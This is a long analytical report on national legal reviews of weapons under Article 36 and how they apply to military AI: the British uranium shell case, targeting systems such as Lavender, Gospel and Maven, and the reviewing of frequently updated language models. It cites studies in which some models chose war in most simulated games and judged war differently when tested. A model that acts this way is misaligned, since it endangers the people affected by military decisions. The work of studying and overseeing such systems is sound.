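Estonia and Finland have recently formalised their procedures for reviewing weapons, and France has issued instructions for its reviewers, the law professor Rain Liivoja wrote in the Lieber Institute's *Protracted Debate, Incremental Progress, Unexpected Outcomes* (2024). Liivoja still thought only "a handful" of states appeared to carry out reviews. Experts who met in Sydney a month later agreed that the practice "remains far from universal", according to the introduction to their report, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *Weapons* (2024).

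### Governments as their own reviewers

When a government does review a weapon, the reviewers usually work for that government, and no outside body checks their conclusion. International inspectors visit nuclear sites and chemical plants to check that states are keeping their promises. Goussac and Liivoja point out in *Legal Reviews of Military AI* (July 2026) that states have agreed on nothing comparable for military AI.

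This matters little when the rule is precise. The Ottawa treaty defines an anti-personnel mine in a few lines, and a mine is a simple device, so even a rushed reviewer should recognise one. It matters much more when the reviewer must decide whether suffering is "unnecessary" or whether troops can aim a weapon well enough. Governments interpret these rules differently, and reviewers apply their own government's interpretation.

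Most governments also keep the results of their reviews secret. Buchan links this secrecy to uneven rigour between reviews, and to doubts about whether some states conduct them at all. Unlike a judge, who can read how other courts decided similar cases, a reviewer may have no way to find out what lawyers for other armies concluded about a missile those armies already own.

Reviews can also come too late. If a lawyer objects after the army has bought a weapon and trained its crews, the government has to write off the money, admit a mistake and find a replacement, whereas it would have lost only some design work had the lawyer objected to the plans. Even an honest reviewer may therefore feel pressure to approve the weapon.

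### The British uranium shell

Charm-3 is a British tank shell made with depleted uranium, a very dense metal that pierces armour well but is slightly radioactive and chemically toxic. Campaigners worried about the long-term health of people living where armies had fired such shells. Nick Harvey, Britain's armed forces minister, told MPs that the Ministry of Defence had reviewed the shell and found it permissible under the Geneva Conventions.

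The review did not exist, and nobody had requested one, according to Physics Today's *UK minister sorry for misleading Parliament over depleted uranium* (2011), which summarised a Guardian report. Harvey apologised, saying he had made the error in good faith, and ordered a review.

Britain had not broken Article 36, because its review duty covers only new weapons and Britain acquired Charm-3 before it ratified the Protocol in January 1998. Harvey said in a parliamentary answer, quoted by the campaign group Article 36, that more than 1,800 weapons and systems in British service were older than the duty, and that every weapon to enter service since 1999 had gone through a formal review.

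A minister told Parliament that government lawyers had cleared a controversial weapon, although no review existed. MPs could not check because Britain keeps its weapons reviews confidential. The false assurance is more troubling than the missing review, because if the minister responsible could be wrong about whether a review existed, outsiders had little hope of judging the quality of other reviews.

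In July, Harvey (2012) gave Parliament the result of the real review, which was that British forces could lawfully use Charm-3 in an international armed conflict. Article 36's *Call for increased transparency in UK weapons reviews* describes a letter in which campaigners and parliamentarians had asked for an open process. Harvey kept the review itself confidential, as legal advice, but summarised its reasoning.

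Rejecting the shell at that point would have weakened the army. It was Britain's only depleted-uranium munition, and Harvey said no shell made from another material had been shown to work comparably well. He called it "necessary in any land battle" against another state's armoured vehicles. The ministry also had to decide whether to extend the life of its remaining stocks, according to Article 36's *UK should review policy on depleted uranium*. The reviewers were therefore judging a weapon the army already depended on, though none of this shows that they bent the law.

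The published reasoning on unnecessary suffering is thin. Harvey cited reassuring studies of long-term health and environmental effects, along with the "continuing military imperative" for keeping the shell. Military need belongs in the test for unnecessary suffering, but the test protects enemy soldiers, and Harvey did not describe what the shell does to a tank's crew or say whether a shell of another metal would injure them less. The reviewers may have considered these questions, but readers can't tell from the summary.

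The main dispute was over how to treat uncertainty. In his summary, Harvey cited "no proven link" between depleted uranium and a significant risk to public health or long-term damage to the environment, and treated that lack of proof as a reason to keep the shell. The UN Environment Programme had urged states to take a precautionary approach, under which a reviewer would count uncertainty about the shell's effects against it.

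The treaty's wording falls between the two. It covers environmental damage that "may be expected", whereas Harvey said the question was whether Charm-3 "will cause" it. The difference could just be loose drafting in a ministerial statement. The shell would probably pass either test, because the damage has to be widespread, long-term and severe at once.

Belgium and Costa Rica have outlawed depleted-uranium weapons, but their bans do not bind Britain, so they do not make the British conclusion wrong. The UK government's paper *Depleted Uranium* says that Canada and the Netherlands sided with Britain in opposing a ban. It also rejects claims of growing evidence of extreme health risks.

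### British cluster munitions

Britain seems to have got the facts wrong about cluster munitions. These weapons scatter many small bombs over a wide area, and some fail to explode until somebody picks them up or steps on them. For years the British government said it had "carefully weighed" their military value against the danger to civilians. According to the group Article 36, it later emerged that the government had made no effort to find out how great the danger was.

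That is a critic's account, based on a report by another campaign organisation, Landmine Action. The group does not say that Britain's "weighing" took place in a formal weapons review. But a formal review could fail in the same way, because lawyers can't weigh harm that nobody has measured. For example, they would need to know how many of the bombs fail to explode on soft ground, not just on a hard test range. Concerns about cluster munitions went back to the 1970s, but in the group's view, governments agreed that the harm was unacceptable only after thousands of civilian casualties and a long campaign.

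Even with good data, a reviewer might have approved cluster bombs. Suppose a British reviewer in 2007 found that troops could drop them on a column of tanks in empty desert. The general rules on attack would not forbid that use, so the reviewer could approve the weapon and tell troops to keep it away from towns. After Britain joined the 2008 convention banning cluster munitions, a reviewer would have to reject the same bomb.

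### Why a review cannot set a new limit

Goussac and Liivoja conclude that a legal review applies the law a state already has. It can show that a weapon breaks an existing rule, but if no rule specifies how much human control an autonomous weapon needs, even the most careful reviewer can't find the weapon in breach of one. National reviews also don't lead governments towards a shared reading of existing rules, since each government reviews its own weapons separately.

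Weapons reviews therefore cannot fully make up for a loose contract. If the Pentagon buys a model under a lawful-use clause and then reviews it, the reviewers will test it against much of the same law that the clause refers to. They may catch a violation that a commander would have missed, but they cannot add a ban on lawful autonomous attacks like the one Anthropic wanted in its contract.

Reviewers arguably have more room than this suggests. Lawand would let them reject a weapon under the Martens clause even where no specific rule forbids it. Harvey listed "possible future trends" in humanitarian law among the factors his reviewers considered. If many governments refused a certain kind of weapon because they thought the law required it, their refusals could help create a rule of customary law.

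The reply is partly persuasive, but it depends on governments doing things they rarely do. The US government rejects Lawand's reading of the Martens clause. Harvey's reviewers looked for a trend against depleted uranium, found no consensus among states, and approved the shell. Refusals can hardly contribute to custom while governments keep them secret, because other states cannot respond to a legal position they don't know about.

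States can still have both weapons reviews and new rules. In the early UN talks on autonomous weapons, the governments that spoke most about reviews were also the most opposed to any binding new rule, so supporters of a ban distrusted reviews. In his Lieber Institute article, Liivoja calls the choice between reviews and new rules a false one. For a ban on "unpredictable" autonomous weapons to have much effect, for example, each state would need someone to examine a weapon and decide whether it was predictable.

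Governments at the talks have come to accept much of this. In 2019 they endorsed a principle that repeats most of Article 36's wording, with a qualification for states outside the Protocol. In 2023 they agreed that reviewers of autonomous weapons should consider a weapon's technical performance, its intended use, and the tasks and types of target it might be given. Goussac and Liivoja add that reviewers learn how the existing rules apply to particular technologies, and that governments will need this knowledge to write sensible new rules.

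### What the secrecy protects

Supporters of weapons reviews say the reviews lead governments to change designs and restrict how troops use weapons. The best public evidence is what governments report about their own reviews, such as the conditions that Dutch reviewers attach to almost everything they approve. Detailed examples of redesigns are hard to find, perhaps partly because a manufacturer has no reason to publicize a fault it fixed after lawyers raised it, and the ministry may not be free to disclose it.

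Some of the secrecy is justified. If the army in the earlier example published its test results, an enemy would learn that a bus with a hot engine can draw the missile away from a tank. It could then park hot vehicles beside its tanks, which would defeat the missile and put more civilians in danger.

In the Lieber Institute's *Transparency and the Experience of the Netherlands* (2024), J.F.R. Boddens Hosang, who heads international law at the Dutch defence ministry, gives other reasons for keeping weapons reviews confidential. A review may contain a manufacturer's trade secrets, such as a product's ingredients. It may also contain information that another government supplied on condition that it stay classified, or that falls under US export controls.

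The Netherlands found that these reasons seldom require a government to withhold a whole review. Its advisory commission, which has existed since 1978, published none of its opinions until 2019. That year it advised the defence minister to re-examine them all. After this was done in 2020, the commission recommended releasing almost everything, with sensitive passages removed, and publishing new opinions whenever possible. The opinions are now on the government's website, in Dutch. Since May 2022, a new law has also made openness the default for Dutch government information.

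Boddens Hosang recommends checking first whether a supposed secret is already public. Armies display their weapons whenever they deploy them, and manufacturers describe their products in press releases and to the trade press. Officials can put anything still secret in a classified annex, or let members of parliament read it in confidence. A review also covers the weapon in general, and usually doesn't include where or when troops will use it in a particular operation.

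He writes that the benefits of openness "far outweigh any concerns" in Dutch experience. As the commission's secretary, he is not a neutral judge of its work, but he would have been among the first to hear about any damage from publication. The Dutch ministry still decides what to remove, so readers cannot be sure that the missing passages are harmless. Even so, if a minister cited a review, a Dutch MP could look for it and would have good reason to ask questions if it had not been published.

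### Sharing methods without results

Most governments will not go as far as the Dutch. Goussac and Liivoja therefore propose that states take the smaller step of explaining how they conduct reviews, at what points in a weapon's life, and against which legal standards. States would not have to disclose what they decided about any weapon. Other states could then see that a government has a working system, which might make them less fearful of what it is building.

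A country with no review process could use descriptions of other countries' procedures to copy Switzerland's timetable or Sweden's mix of lawyers, doctors and engineers. But a description of a procedure is weak evidence that officials follow it. Britain had a review process in 2011, and its minister still cited a review that had never happened. Only publishing the results, or at least a list of the weapons reviewed, would have exposed that mistake quickly.

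States have shared a fair amount about their review methods. Nine described their review systems for Boulanin and Verbruggen's collection in 2017, and Denmark published its regulation on reviews in 2018. In 2020 France proposed that states exchange information on their procedures and define best practices together. Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United States jointly proposed a set of good practices at the UN talks in 2022.

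Australia has also convened expert meetings on reviewing autonomous weapons. The first two were in Sydney, in March 2023 and April 2024, and the third was in Geneva in March 2025. Government experts spent the first day of the Geneva meeting presenting their national practices, according to *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025).

Experts from eight states attended the 2024 meeting: Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and the United States. The organisers called the participants a community of "like-minded States". These governments can learn much from one another, but most are allies or friendly neutrals with little reason to fear each other's weapons. They worry far more about the weapons of Russia and China, which were not among the eight.

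## Whether a general-purpose model has to be reviewed

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to review an AI system only if it is a weapon, a means of warfare or a method of warfare. The Protocol defines none of these terms. According to Klonowska (2022), its drafters left them open on purpose so that states could not escape the duty by redefining their tools. But the vagueness also lets governments disagree about whether the duty covers software that does not fire weapons.

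### Weapon, means and method

A weapon is an instrument for carrying out attacks, which the Protocol defines as acts of violence against the adversary. Some states, including France and Germany, also count certain operations that only damage data or stop computers from working as attacks. In their view, a model that broke into an enemy's air-defence network and shut it down could be a weapon.

Reviewers examine the whole weapon system, including any sensor or software that is an "integral element" of the weapon. Buchan applies this test to Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets and mortars. Iron Dome detects a rocket, predicts whether it will hit a populated area, decides whether to intercept it, and adjusts the interceptor's course. The process runs without interruption from identifying the rocket to engaging it, so Buchan treats the software and the interceptor as a single weapon system.

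The usual test for a means of warfare is whether equipment has "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of a force. It comes from a 2003 article by Justin McClelland, a British officer who reviewed weapons. A mine-clearing vehicle meets this test because it opens the way for an attack, even though it hurts nobody. On an older reading, "means" refers only to a weapon's design and "methods" to how troops will use it, so the vehicle would need no review. The Dutch and Swiss governments wrote in 2017 that it was "up for debate" what counts as a means apart from weapons.

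A method of warfare has to be an established practice, such as high-altitude bombing, rather than one pilot's choice of altitude on one mission. Buchan's AI example is attacking with drone swarms, which a state would have to review as a method even if it had already approved the individual drone.

### The narrower American category

The Pentagon reviews "weapons or weapon systems", but not all means and methods of warfare. A commercial product can still need a review if it is a weapon or part of one. The U.S. Army's *Legal Review of Weapons and Weapon Systems* (2019) expressly covers "off-the-shelf" purchases and cyber weapons. Army rules from 1979 limited a weapon system to components "having a direct injuring or damaging effect", and software that only lists targets has no such effect.

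Suppose a program spots a rocket launcher, chooses a drone to attack it and sends the drone. The program is an integral element of the weapon, so Pentagon lawyers should review both together. If the Pentagon adds a button that an officer must press before the drone leaves, a Pentagon lawyer could call the program a decision-support system and review only the drone. A state that is party to the Protocol and follows Buchan would review the program in both cases, as part of a weapon system without the button and as a means of warfare with it.

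A military lawyer may still advise on the strike, but sees one proposed target at a time and may not know how often the program is wrong unless it has been reviewed or tested in some other way.

### Lavender, Gospel and Where's Daddy?

The best-known test case for these categories is a group of three systems that Israel has reportedly used in the war in Gaza since 2023. Article 36 does not bind Israel, but the systems raise the question of what a party to the Protocol would have to review. Buchan's account relies on reporting by +972 Magazine, the Guardian and Human Rights Watch.

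Lavender combines data about people in Gaza and marks those it identifies as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones. Human analysts check the names, senior intelligence officers decide whom to target, and planners choose when and how to attack. Another system, Where's Daddy?, tracks the marked people to their homes, because the military considers strikes there more effective than strikes on tunnels or bunkers. Gospel works much like Lavender but proposes buildings and other structures as targets. The Israeli military disputes parts of this reporting and has described Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence.

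Buchan considers all three systems means of warfare because they help a force find people and structures to attack, which directly affects its offensive capability. He thinks it makes no difference that a human makes the final decision. Where's Daddy? arguably raises a second question, because regularly attacking fighters at home could itself be a method of warfare. Such attacks endanger families and neighbours even when the software has found the right man.

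Klonowska, writing before the war, proposed four criteria for deciding whether to review something that is not a weapon. They are whether using it could break international law, whether it is integral to critical decisions such as targeting, whether it produces information that troops can act on, and whether the military intends to use it in fighting. A camera that only displays video does not meet the third criterion. Software that matches faces in the video with a list of suspects could meet all four. The three Israeli systems would also meet all four if the reporting is accurate.

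The International Committee of the Red Cross also favours review. It treats decision-support systems as means of warfare when they are part of a weapon platform, and as methods of warfare when they influence how forces use weapons, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025). Blanchard and Bruun themselves find the duty to review "less clear" for decision-support systems than for autonomous weapons, because decision-support systems inform legal judgements without carrying them out.

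On the narrower view, an officer who approves a name from Lavender has the same duties as one who gets the name from an informant, and informants don't require a weapons review. This comparison holds only if the officer really decides. Blanchard and Bruun warn that time pressure and excessive trust in computers can reduce a person to passively approving recommendations, which makes the system an autonomous weapon in practice. They describe Gospel as reportedly geared towards moving quickly from recommendation to attack. If so, a review has to cover the approval procedure as well as the software, because the same software could be much safer where officers have more time to consider each recommendation.

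The limits of the duty to review are also unclear. Buchan excludes software that maps terrain or helps aircraft and ships navigate. But planners use maps to choose targets, and an outdated label in a database can lead to a missile strike on a school, as reportedly happened in Iran. Klonowska's distinction between displaying and interpreting information works well for the camera but less well for a map that labels a building as a barracks. If every database used in targeting counted as a means of warfare, reviewers might have hundreds to examine.

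Some of the usual legal tests hardly apply to software that recommends targets, such as Gospel. A list of targets cannot cause unnecessary suffering in the way a barbed bullet can, and no treaty bans it, so a reviewer would probably never reject Gospel outright. The reviewer could still require that analysts see the evidence behind each recommendation and have enough time to check it. These conditions could save lives, so the case for review is strong when a system recommends particular people or buildings, though much weaker when it produces a general map.

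### One model, five jobs

An army that is a party to the Protocol buys one language model and gives it five jobs in a campaign to retake a town. The table applies Buchan's and Klonowska's views to that army and shows what the Pentagon's narrower category would probably require.

| Job | Army bound by Article 36 | Pentagon | What remains unreviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling supplies | No review | No review | The model's whole role in supply |
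| Translating intercepts | Review as a means if the translations feed into targeting | Probably no review | Translations made for other purposes |
| Summarising intelligence | Review as a means if the summaries feed into targeting | Probably no review | Summaries for general briefings |
| Proposing targets | Review as a means | Probably no review if a person orders each strike | Whether a particular strike is lawful |
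| Steering an armed drone | Review as part of a weapon system | Review as part of a weapon system | The model's work outside the drone |

The supply schedule affects which guns can fire, but its link to any particular attack is remote. Klonowska would exclude it from review because it does not support critical decisions in the fighting. A mistake could still harm civilians. If the model sent the guided shells to the wrong battery, the gunners nearest the town might have only less accurate shells.

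Whether the translations must be reviewed depends on who reads them. Suppose a man says on the phone that he will bring "the pipes" to a house tonight, and the model translates this as "the launch tubes". The mistake may do no harm in an archive, but in a targeting office it could cause a plumber to be mistaken for a member of a rocket crew. Klonowska expressly lists software that "translates" information among the things a reviewer should consider. But the army may not know in advance which office will use a translation, and an officer can forward one in seconds.

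A summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. If the model condenses 40 reports about a building into one paragraph, it might leave out the report that two families have moved into the basement. A reviewer who only checked the paragraph for false statements would approve it, so the tests must also check for omissions.

Proposing targets is the use most similar to what Gospel does. A reviewer can measure how often the model misclassifies civilian buildings as military and set conditions for its use, but the commander would still have to judge each strike.

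The drone is the easiest case because it carries a weapon. *The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, 2025) describes how a generative model could turn spoken commands into plans for a weapon and help it navigate and interpret its sensor data. The model could also misread a command, so a drone told to "follow the lorry" might follow it across a border that the commander never meant it to cross. An unarmed drone would need a review as a means of warfare only if its work fed into targeting, and the Pentagon might not review it at all.

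Reviewing each job separately could miss mistakes that pass from one job to another. The wrong translation of "pipes" might reach the summary as a report of a rocket team, then push the house up the target list and send the drone there. An officer might think that three separate sources had confirmed the target, when all three relied on the same mistranslation. Someone therefore has to test the jobs together, but neither Article 36 nor the Pentagon's rules clearly assign anyone to do this when the jobs belong to different offices.

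### Language models in Venezuela and Iran

US forces have reportedly used Claude in at least two operations in 2026, the first being the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that US forces got access to Claude through Palantir, but could not verify it (*US used Anthropic's Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports*, 2026). Anthropic would not say whether anyone had used Claude in any particular operation (Fox News, *AI tool Claude helped capture Venezuelan dictator Maduro in US military raid*). *The Cost of Conscience* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) cites an Axios report that Claude helped "plan and execute" the raid, which could mean anything from translating documents to choosing the route.

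More is public about the war with Iran. Fox News (2026) reported that the US military confirmed using "advanced AI tools" there and said that humans made the final decisions. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal's list of Claude's tasks: "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". "Target identification" could mean that Claude proposed a building itself, or that it summarised reports about a building an analyst already suspected.

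US forces probably used Claude through the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for intelligence and targeting. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) explains in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* that Maven puts data from satellites, drones, radar and other sources on one map. Image-recognition models mark possible targets. A user can then select one, compare the aircraft or missiles that could hit it, order the strike and watch the result in the same program.

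In Maven, language models let users ask questions about documents and build their own AI assistants. A former technology chief of the project said they can also find patterns in thousands of detections and help develop courses of action. An unnamed official told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models make targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition.

*AI in Iran* (Forecast International, 2026) argues that many commentators have given Claude too much credit or blame and that Maven matters more. A review of Claude alone would miss the image-recognition models, the data and the button that orders a strike. But a review of Maven that left out Claude would also be incomplete if analysts relied on Claude's summaries.

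The pace of the campaign makes the question more urgent. US Central Command counted 1,000 targets struck on the first day and more than 13,000 by 9 April, according to Vision of Humanity (2026). The first day's total averages one target every 86 seconds, but many teams were working at once and could have prepared some targets long before the war, so the average doesn't show how long anyone took to approve a strike. Even a small error rate would matter at that scale. If one target in 200 were wrong, 65 of the 13,000 would be mistakes.

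None of these accounts mentions a legal review of Claude or Maven. The Pentagon could have conducted one in secret, since it classifies its review records. It could also have decided that its policy did not require one, because a person orders each strike.

### What a reviewer would examine

Reviewers judge a weapon by its normal or expected use, which is easy to identify for a mortar. A lawful-use contract does not specify how a language model is expected to be used, so the reviewer has to find out from the people who will use it.

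An army may not use a model as it planned to. Suppose it approves a model only for summarising intelligence. An officer pastes in 30 reports and asks, "Which of these buildings should we hit first?" and the model answers. A reviewer could hardly dismiss this as misuse, because it is a natural question to ask a program that accepts any question. If the reviewer can foresee that many officers will do the same, proposing targets is part of the model's expected use, even if the army approved it only for summarising.

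The army could review the model itself, the product built on it, or each use. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) is mainly about policies such as export controls, but its definition of a weaponised AI system would favour reviewing the model. Under that definition, a system is weaponised if it has an "objective immediate capability" to cause harm, whatever its developer intended. A legal review of the model could reveal weaknesses that every product built on it would share, such as a tendency to invent sources. But a model that can find a flaw in enemy software can also help repair the army's own, so a list of its capabilities would not show what the army plans to do with it.

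Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that people should debate particular military systems and their applications rather than military AI in general. This favours reviewing a product such as Maven, which has known data sources, users and permissions, and which testers can watch people use. Weapons reviewers already treat a missile and its sensor this way. But Maven lets its users build new assistants without writing code, so a user could create a target-ranking tool the day after lawyers approved the product.

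Reviewing each use would fit the law best, because the legality of most military AI depends on the circumstances of its use. But CSIS estimates that Maven has roughly 80,000 users. If each made only ten requests a day, lawyers would have 800,000 requests to review each day. Realistically, they could examine only recurring kinds of use and would have to leave individual strikes to the commander's legal adviser.

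The most workable unit to review is therefore a product in a defined job. An army might approve Maven, with a particular language model, for ranking military buildings in a war against another state's armed forces. It could require two analysts to read the original reports before a strike, and forbid officers from using the tool to pick out individuals until that use has had its own review. The army should also check its logs to see what officers ask the tool, since a rule that everyone ignores would not limit the expected use.

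Even this review would need help from several companies because, as Goussac and Liivoja point out, private developers hold much of the information and expertise a reviewer needs. For Claude in Maven, Anthropic knows how it trained the model, Palantir knows how it connected the model to the data, and the Pentagon knows how officers use the system. A reviewer who consulted only one of them could easily approve a system that none of the three had tested as a whole.

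### A wider duty from Common Article 1

Goussac and Liivoja suggest avoiding some of the argument about categories by relying on Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which obliges states to respect and ensure respect for the law of war. They read it as a duty of due diligence, which requires a state to take reasonable steps to prevent violations. A state that fields an AI system without checking whether troops can use it lawfully has not taken such a step. On their reading, the duty applies whether or not the system is a "new weapon, means or method of warfare", and it can also apply after the system has entered service.

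This would help with the translations and summaries, because a reviewer would only have to ask whether mistakes in them could foreseeably lead to a violation. It would help even more with uses outside targeting. If an army used a model to sort captured people into prisoners of war and civilians, the model would not be a means of warfare on any ordinary reading, so Article 36 probably would not cover it. But the Geneva Conventions set out how an army must treat each group, and a wrong label could deprive someone of prisoner-of-war protections.

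The argument needs an extra step to cover targeting, because Common Article 1 refers to the Conventions, which mostly protect people who are wounded, captured or under enemy control. The detailed rules on attack are in Additional Protocol I and customary law. Buchan and the Red Cross supply that step by treating the duty to ensure respect as part of customary law, where it covers humanitarian law as a whole. Even then, the duty would not cover a model that profiles Americans in peacetime, because humanitarian law does not apply to that use.

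Due diligence is also a loose standard. The proposal gives a good reason to review decision-support systems, but a government could accept that it must take reasonable steps and still maintain that training its officers and having lawyers advise on strikes are enough. Common Article 1 does not mention a review, let alone specify who should conduct it or what evidence they need.

The Pentagon could widen its reviews without settling any of this, because its own policy determines what must be reviewed. In 2011 the U.S. Air Force changed its definition of a weapon and began requiring legal reviews of cyber capabilities intended for cyberspace operations. A similar instruction could cover any software that recommends people or buildings to attack, even if an officer still has to launch the attack.

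## Whether reviews can keep up with changing software

An army can rely on the review of a missile for years because stored missiles change little after testing. Suppliers of general-purpose models, however, release new versions every few months and sometimes alter a version already in use. Even if an army reviews a model thoroughly in March, its officers may be using software in June that no reviewer has examined.

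### The 30-day target

Hegseth wrote in the Department of War's January 2026 memorandum that the Pentagon cannot work with models that are "months or years old". He told its Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange deliveries so that the military can deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. He also made meeting this deadline a "primary procurement criterion", so a supplier that needs 90 days to prepare a military version could lose a contract to one that needs 30.

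A sensible argument for speed is that new models usually make fewer mistakes than old ones, so an army that waits for an update keeps making mistakes it could have avoided. If the old model gets one target in 200 wrong and the new one gets one in 400 wrong, keeping the old model in a campaign as large as the one against Iran would add more than 30 wrong targets.

Hegseth's argument was about competition with other countries. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely a model's behaviour matches what people want from it. The memorandum does not mention legal reviews, but it does mention "test and evaluation and certification" in a sentence about eliminating "blockers". That sentence ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that Hegseth saw testing itself as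 an obstacle, although he could have meant removing obstacles to testing.

Article 36 sets no deadline for a review, and the time governments spend reviewing conventional weapons is a poor guide to how long it would take to review a software update. A lawyer could probably read a well-prepared file on a new model in a few days, but somebody would first have to test the model in each job the army gives it.

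### Replacing Claude on classified networks

The Pentagon has already replaced the model in tools its staff were using. After the break with Anthropic, it began moving its classified systems from Claude to other companies' models. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quoted the Pentagon's Emil Michael as saying on 10 September that about 90% of the work had moved. The work on Palantir's Maven had moved "months ago", and Michael expected to finish the rest by the end of the month.

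A program like Maven typically combines an analyst's question with documents and standing instructions, sends them to a language model, and displays the reply. Engineers can send the same material to another company's model without changing the analyst's interface, but the answers may differ. Suppose the instructions are to list only buildings that two reports describe as military. One model might detect that the second report on a building copies the first and leave the building out, while another might count both reports and list it.

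Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model, and found xAI's Grok "way faster" than both. Speed and ease of use matter, but they don't measure how often a model mistakes a school for a barracks. The Pentagon may also have measured such error rates without announcing it.

Experiments outside the military show that two capable models can behave very differently under the same rules. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) tested four models in simplified games in which states could go to war. War broke out in 96.3% of the games that GPT-5 played, but in only 32.5% of those that Anthropic's Sonnet played. A reviewer therefore could not assume that test results for Claude also hold for ChatGPT or Grok. The games were about starting wars, not choosing targets, so they do not show that Maven became more dangerous when the Pentagon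 replaced Claude.

Michael also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, since the supplier might fall behind its competitors. Having several models gives the military a backup, and analysts could use one to check another. It also requires more testing, because each model must be tested separately for each job.

### When an update makes a system "new"

Article 36 requires a state to review only new systems, so the state has to decide when an update makes an approved system a new one. Buchan argues that this happens when the change is material, which depends on the facts of each case. If an army modifies its network defence software so that the software can also pursue attackers into their own networks, the army must review it again. If engineers make a drone smaller and lighter to save fuel, the earlier approval stands because the drone still does the same job.

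Adding AI to an existing weapon would normally count as a material change. An article in the legal magazine JUSTICE treats AI upgrades to munitions such as Israel's Spike LR II missile as falling under Article 36. Replacing one version of a language model with the next is harder to classify.

Britain's Ministry of Defence said in 2016 that any change in a system's use or capability would lead to a further review. Almost every new language model can do something its predecessor could not, so on a literal reading Britain would have to review nearly every release.

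Other lawyers want reviewers to stay involved for as long as a system exists. Australia's 2024 guide extends the review of an autonomous weapon "from its inception, through acquisition and during its in-service use". Buchan cites this guide and an article by Damian Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders as examples of a view he rejects. He thinks Article 36 does not require continuous review. A state could agree with him about the treaty and still adopt lifecycle review as a policy.

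The table applies both approaches to a language model that lists military buildings for an army's analysts. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions the model receives before each question. A tool is software the model can use, such as a search engine.

| Change | Buchan's material-change test | Lifecycle review |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier retrains the model, which keeps the same job | Unclear until somebody tests the new version | Reviewers look at new test results before the update |
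| A new system prompt tells the model to rank the buildings for attack | New review, because the job has changed | New review |
| A new system prompt changes only the layout of the list | Probably no review | Brief check |
| Engineers connect the model to a drone's controls | New review, because the model can now take part in an attack | New review |
| Engineers connect the model to a weather forecast | Probably no review | Brief check |

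The two approaches differ most over retraining. If only the system's job matters, a retrained model that still lists buildings does not count as new. But if it mistakes twice as many schools for barracks as before, the change matters to anyone applying the rules on attack. An army using Buchan's test would therefore have to check the retrained model's performance before it knew whether a review was required.

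Technical changes that look harmless can have large effects. Engineers often compress a model, storing its numbers less precisely so that it can run on a laptop. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compressed three small models and measured how often their battlefield decisions complied with the law of war. Compliance fell from 31.0% to 7.5% for one of them, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. The uncompressed version was already unfit for targeting, but a reviewer who knew only that the model's job was unchanged could not have predicted the size of the drop.

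A small change to the wording of a prompt can also change a model's judgments. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they would be to start a war. Adding one sentence to the prompt lowered the average from 20.7 to 7.3. Even if a new sentence in a system prompt does not give the model a new task, an army could not safely assume that the model's judgments will stay the same.

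Lifecycle review also catches problems that arise when nobody has changed the software. If the enemy stops moving its soldiers in army lorries and starts using delivery vans, the model's old test results no longer show how well it does its job. Buchan would require a new review if the state's legal obligations changed, for example because it joined a treaty, but his test for material change covers changes to the weapon, not changes in the enemy's behaviour.

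Lifecycle review takes a lot of work, and a legal office that has to check every new prompt may end up approving most of them without reading them. For general-purpose models, the best approach is probably to test every change and have lawyers review only those that affect the model's task, permissions or test results.

### What cyber weapons teach

Military lawyers already have some experience of software that changes often. Programmers usually build a cyber weapon for one operation or target and may have to modify it repeatedly, as Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano explain in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025). If the enemy updates the software on its radar, for example, code written to shut the radar down may stop working. Vestner and Borgesano think lawyers may need to repeat their reviews as conditions change, even during a war.

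Vestner and Borgesano take their threshold for a new review from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert group's book on how international law applies to cyber operations. The manual calls for a new review after "significant changes" to a weapon, but not after "minor changes" that leave its operational effects alone. For a language model, this test is more useful than asking whether the model's job has changed, because a higher error rate is an operational effect. They admit that the boundary is hard to draw in practice.

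Germany reviews cyber tools while planning an operation and combines the review with the duty to take precautions in attack, so a military lawyer advising the commander can consider the tool, the target and the likely effects on civilians together. This is much faster than sending a file to a committee in the capital, and Vestner and Borgesano suggest the approach as a template for reviewing AI.

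Legal review in the field would work less well for a language model than for a cyber weapon. Programmers can usually read a cyber weapon's code and work out what it will do to one known system. Nobody can predict what a language model will do by reading its billions of numbers, and a lawyer at a field headquarters could not test it on thousands of buildings before an attack planned for the next morning. Buchan warns more generally that commanders and their legal advisers may lack the technical knowledge to review AI. An army could have a central team test each version of the model, while the lawyer in the field checks whether the planned operation falls within the tested conditions.

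Armies also practise cyber operations on "cyber ranges", closed networks that imitate an enemy's systems. A range for language models could contain old intelligence reports, maps and radio messages from an operation whose outcome the testers know. But Vestner and Borgesano point out that a range never fully reproduces the real world. Old reports would also not contain the enemy's newest tactics.

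### What a reviewer needs from tests

A reviewer of a targeting tool needs to know how often it is wrong, under what conditions, and what kinds of mistake it makes. The kind of mistake matters because the army could miss an opportunity if the tool leaves an enemy depot off a list, but patients could die if it adds a hospital. For an anti-tank missile, a few hundred trials can answer most of these questions. Boulanin wrote in 2025 that no formal methods existed for evaluating how reliable generative AI is. Testers can still run trials, but not for every situation in which the model will be used.

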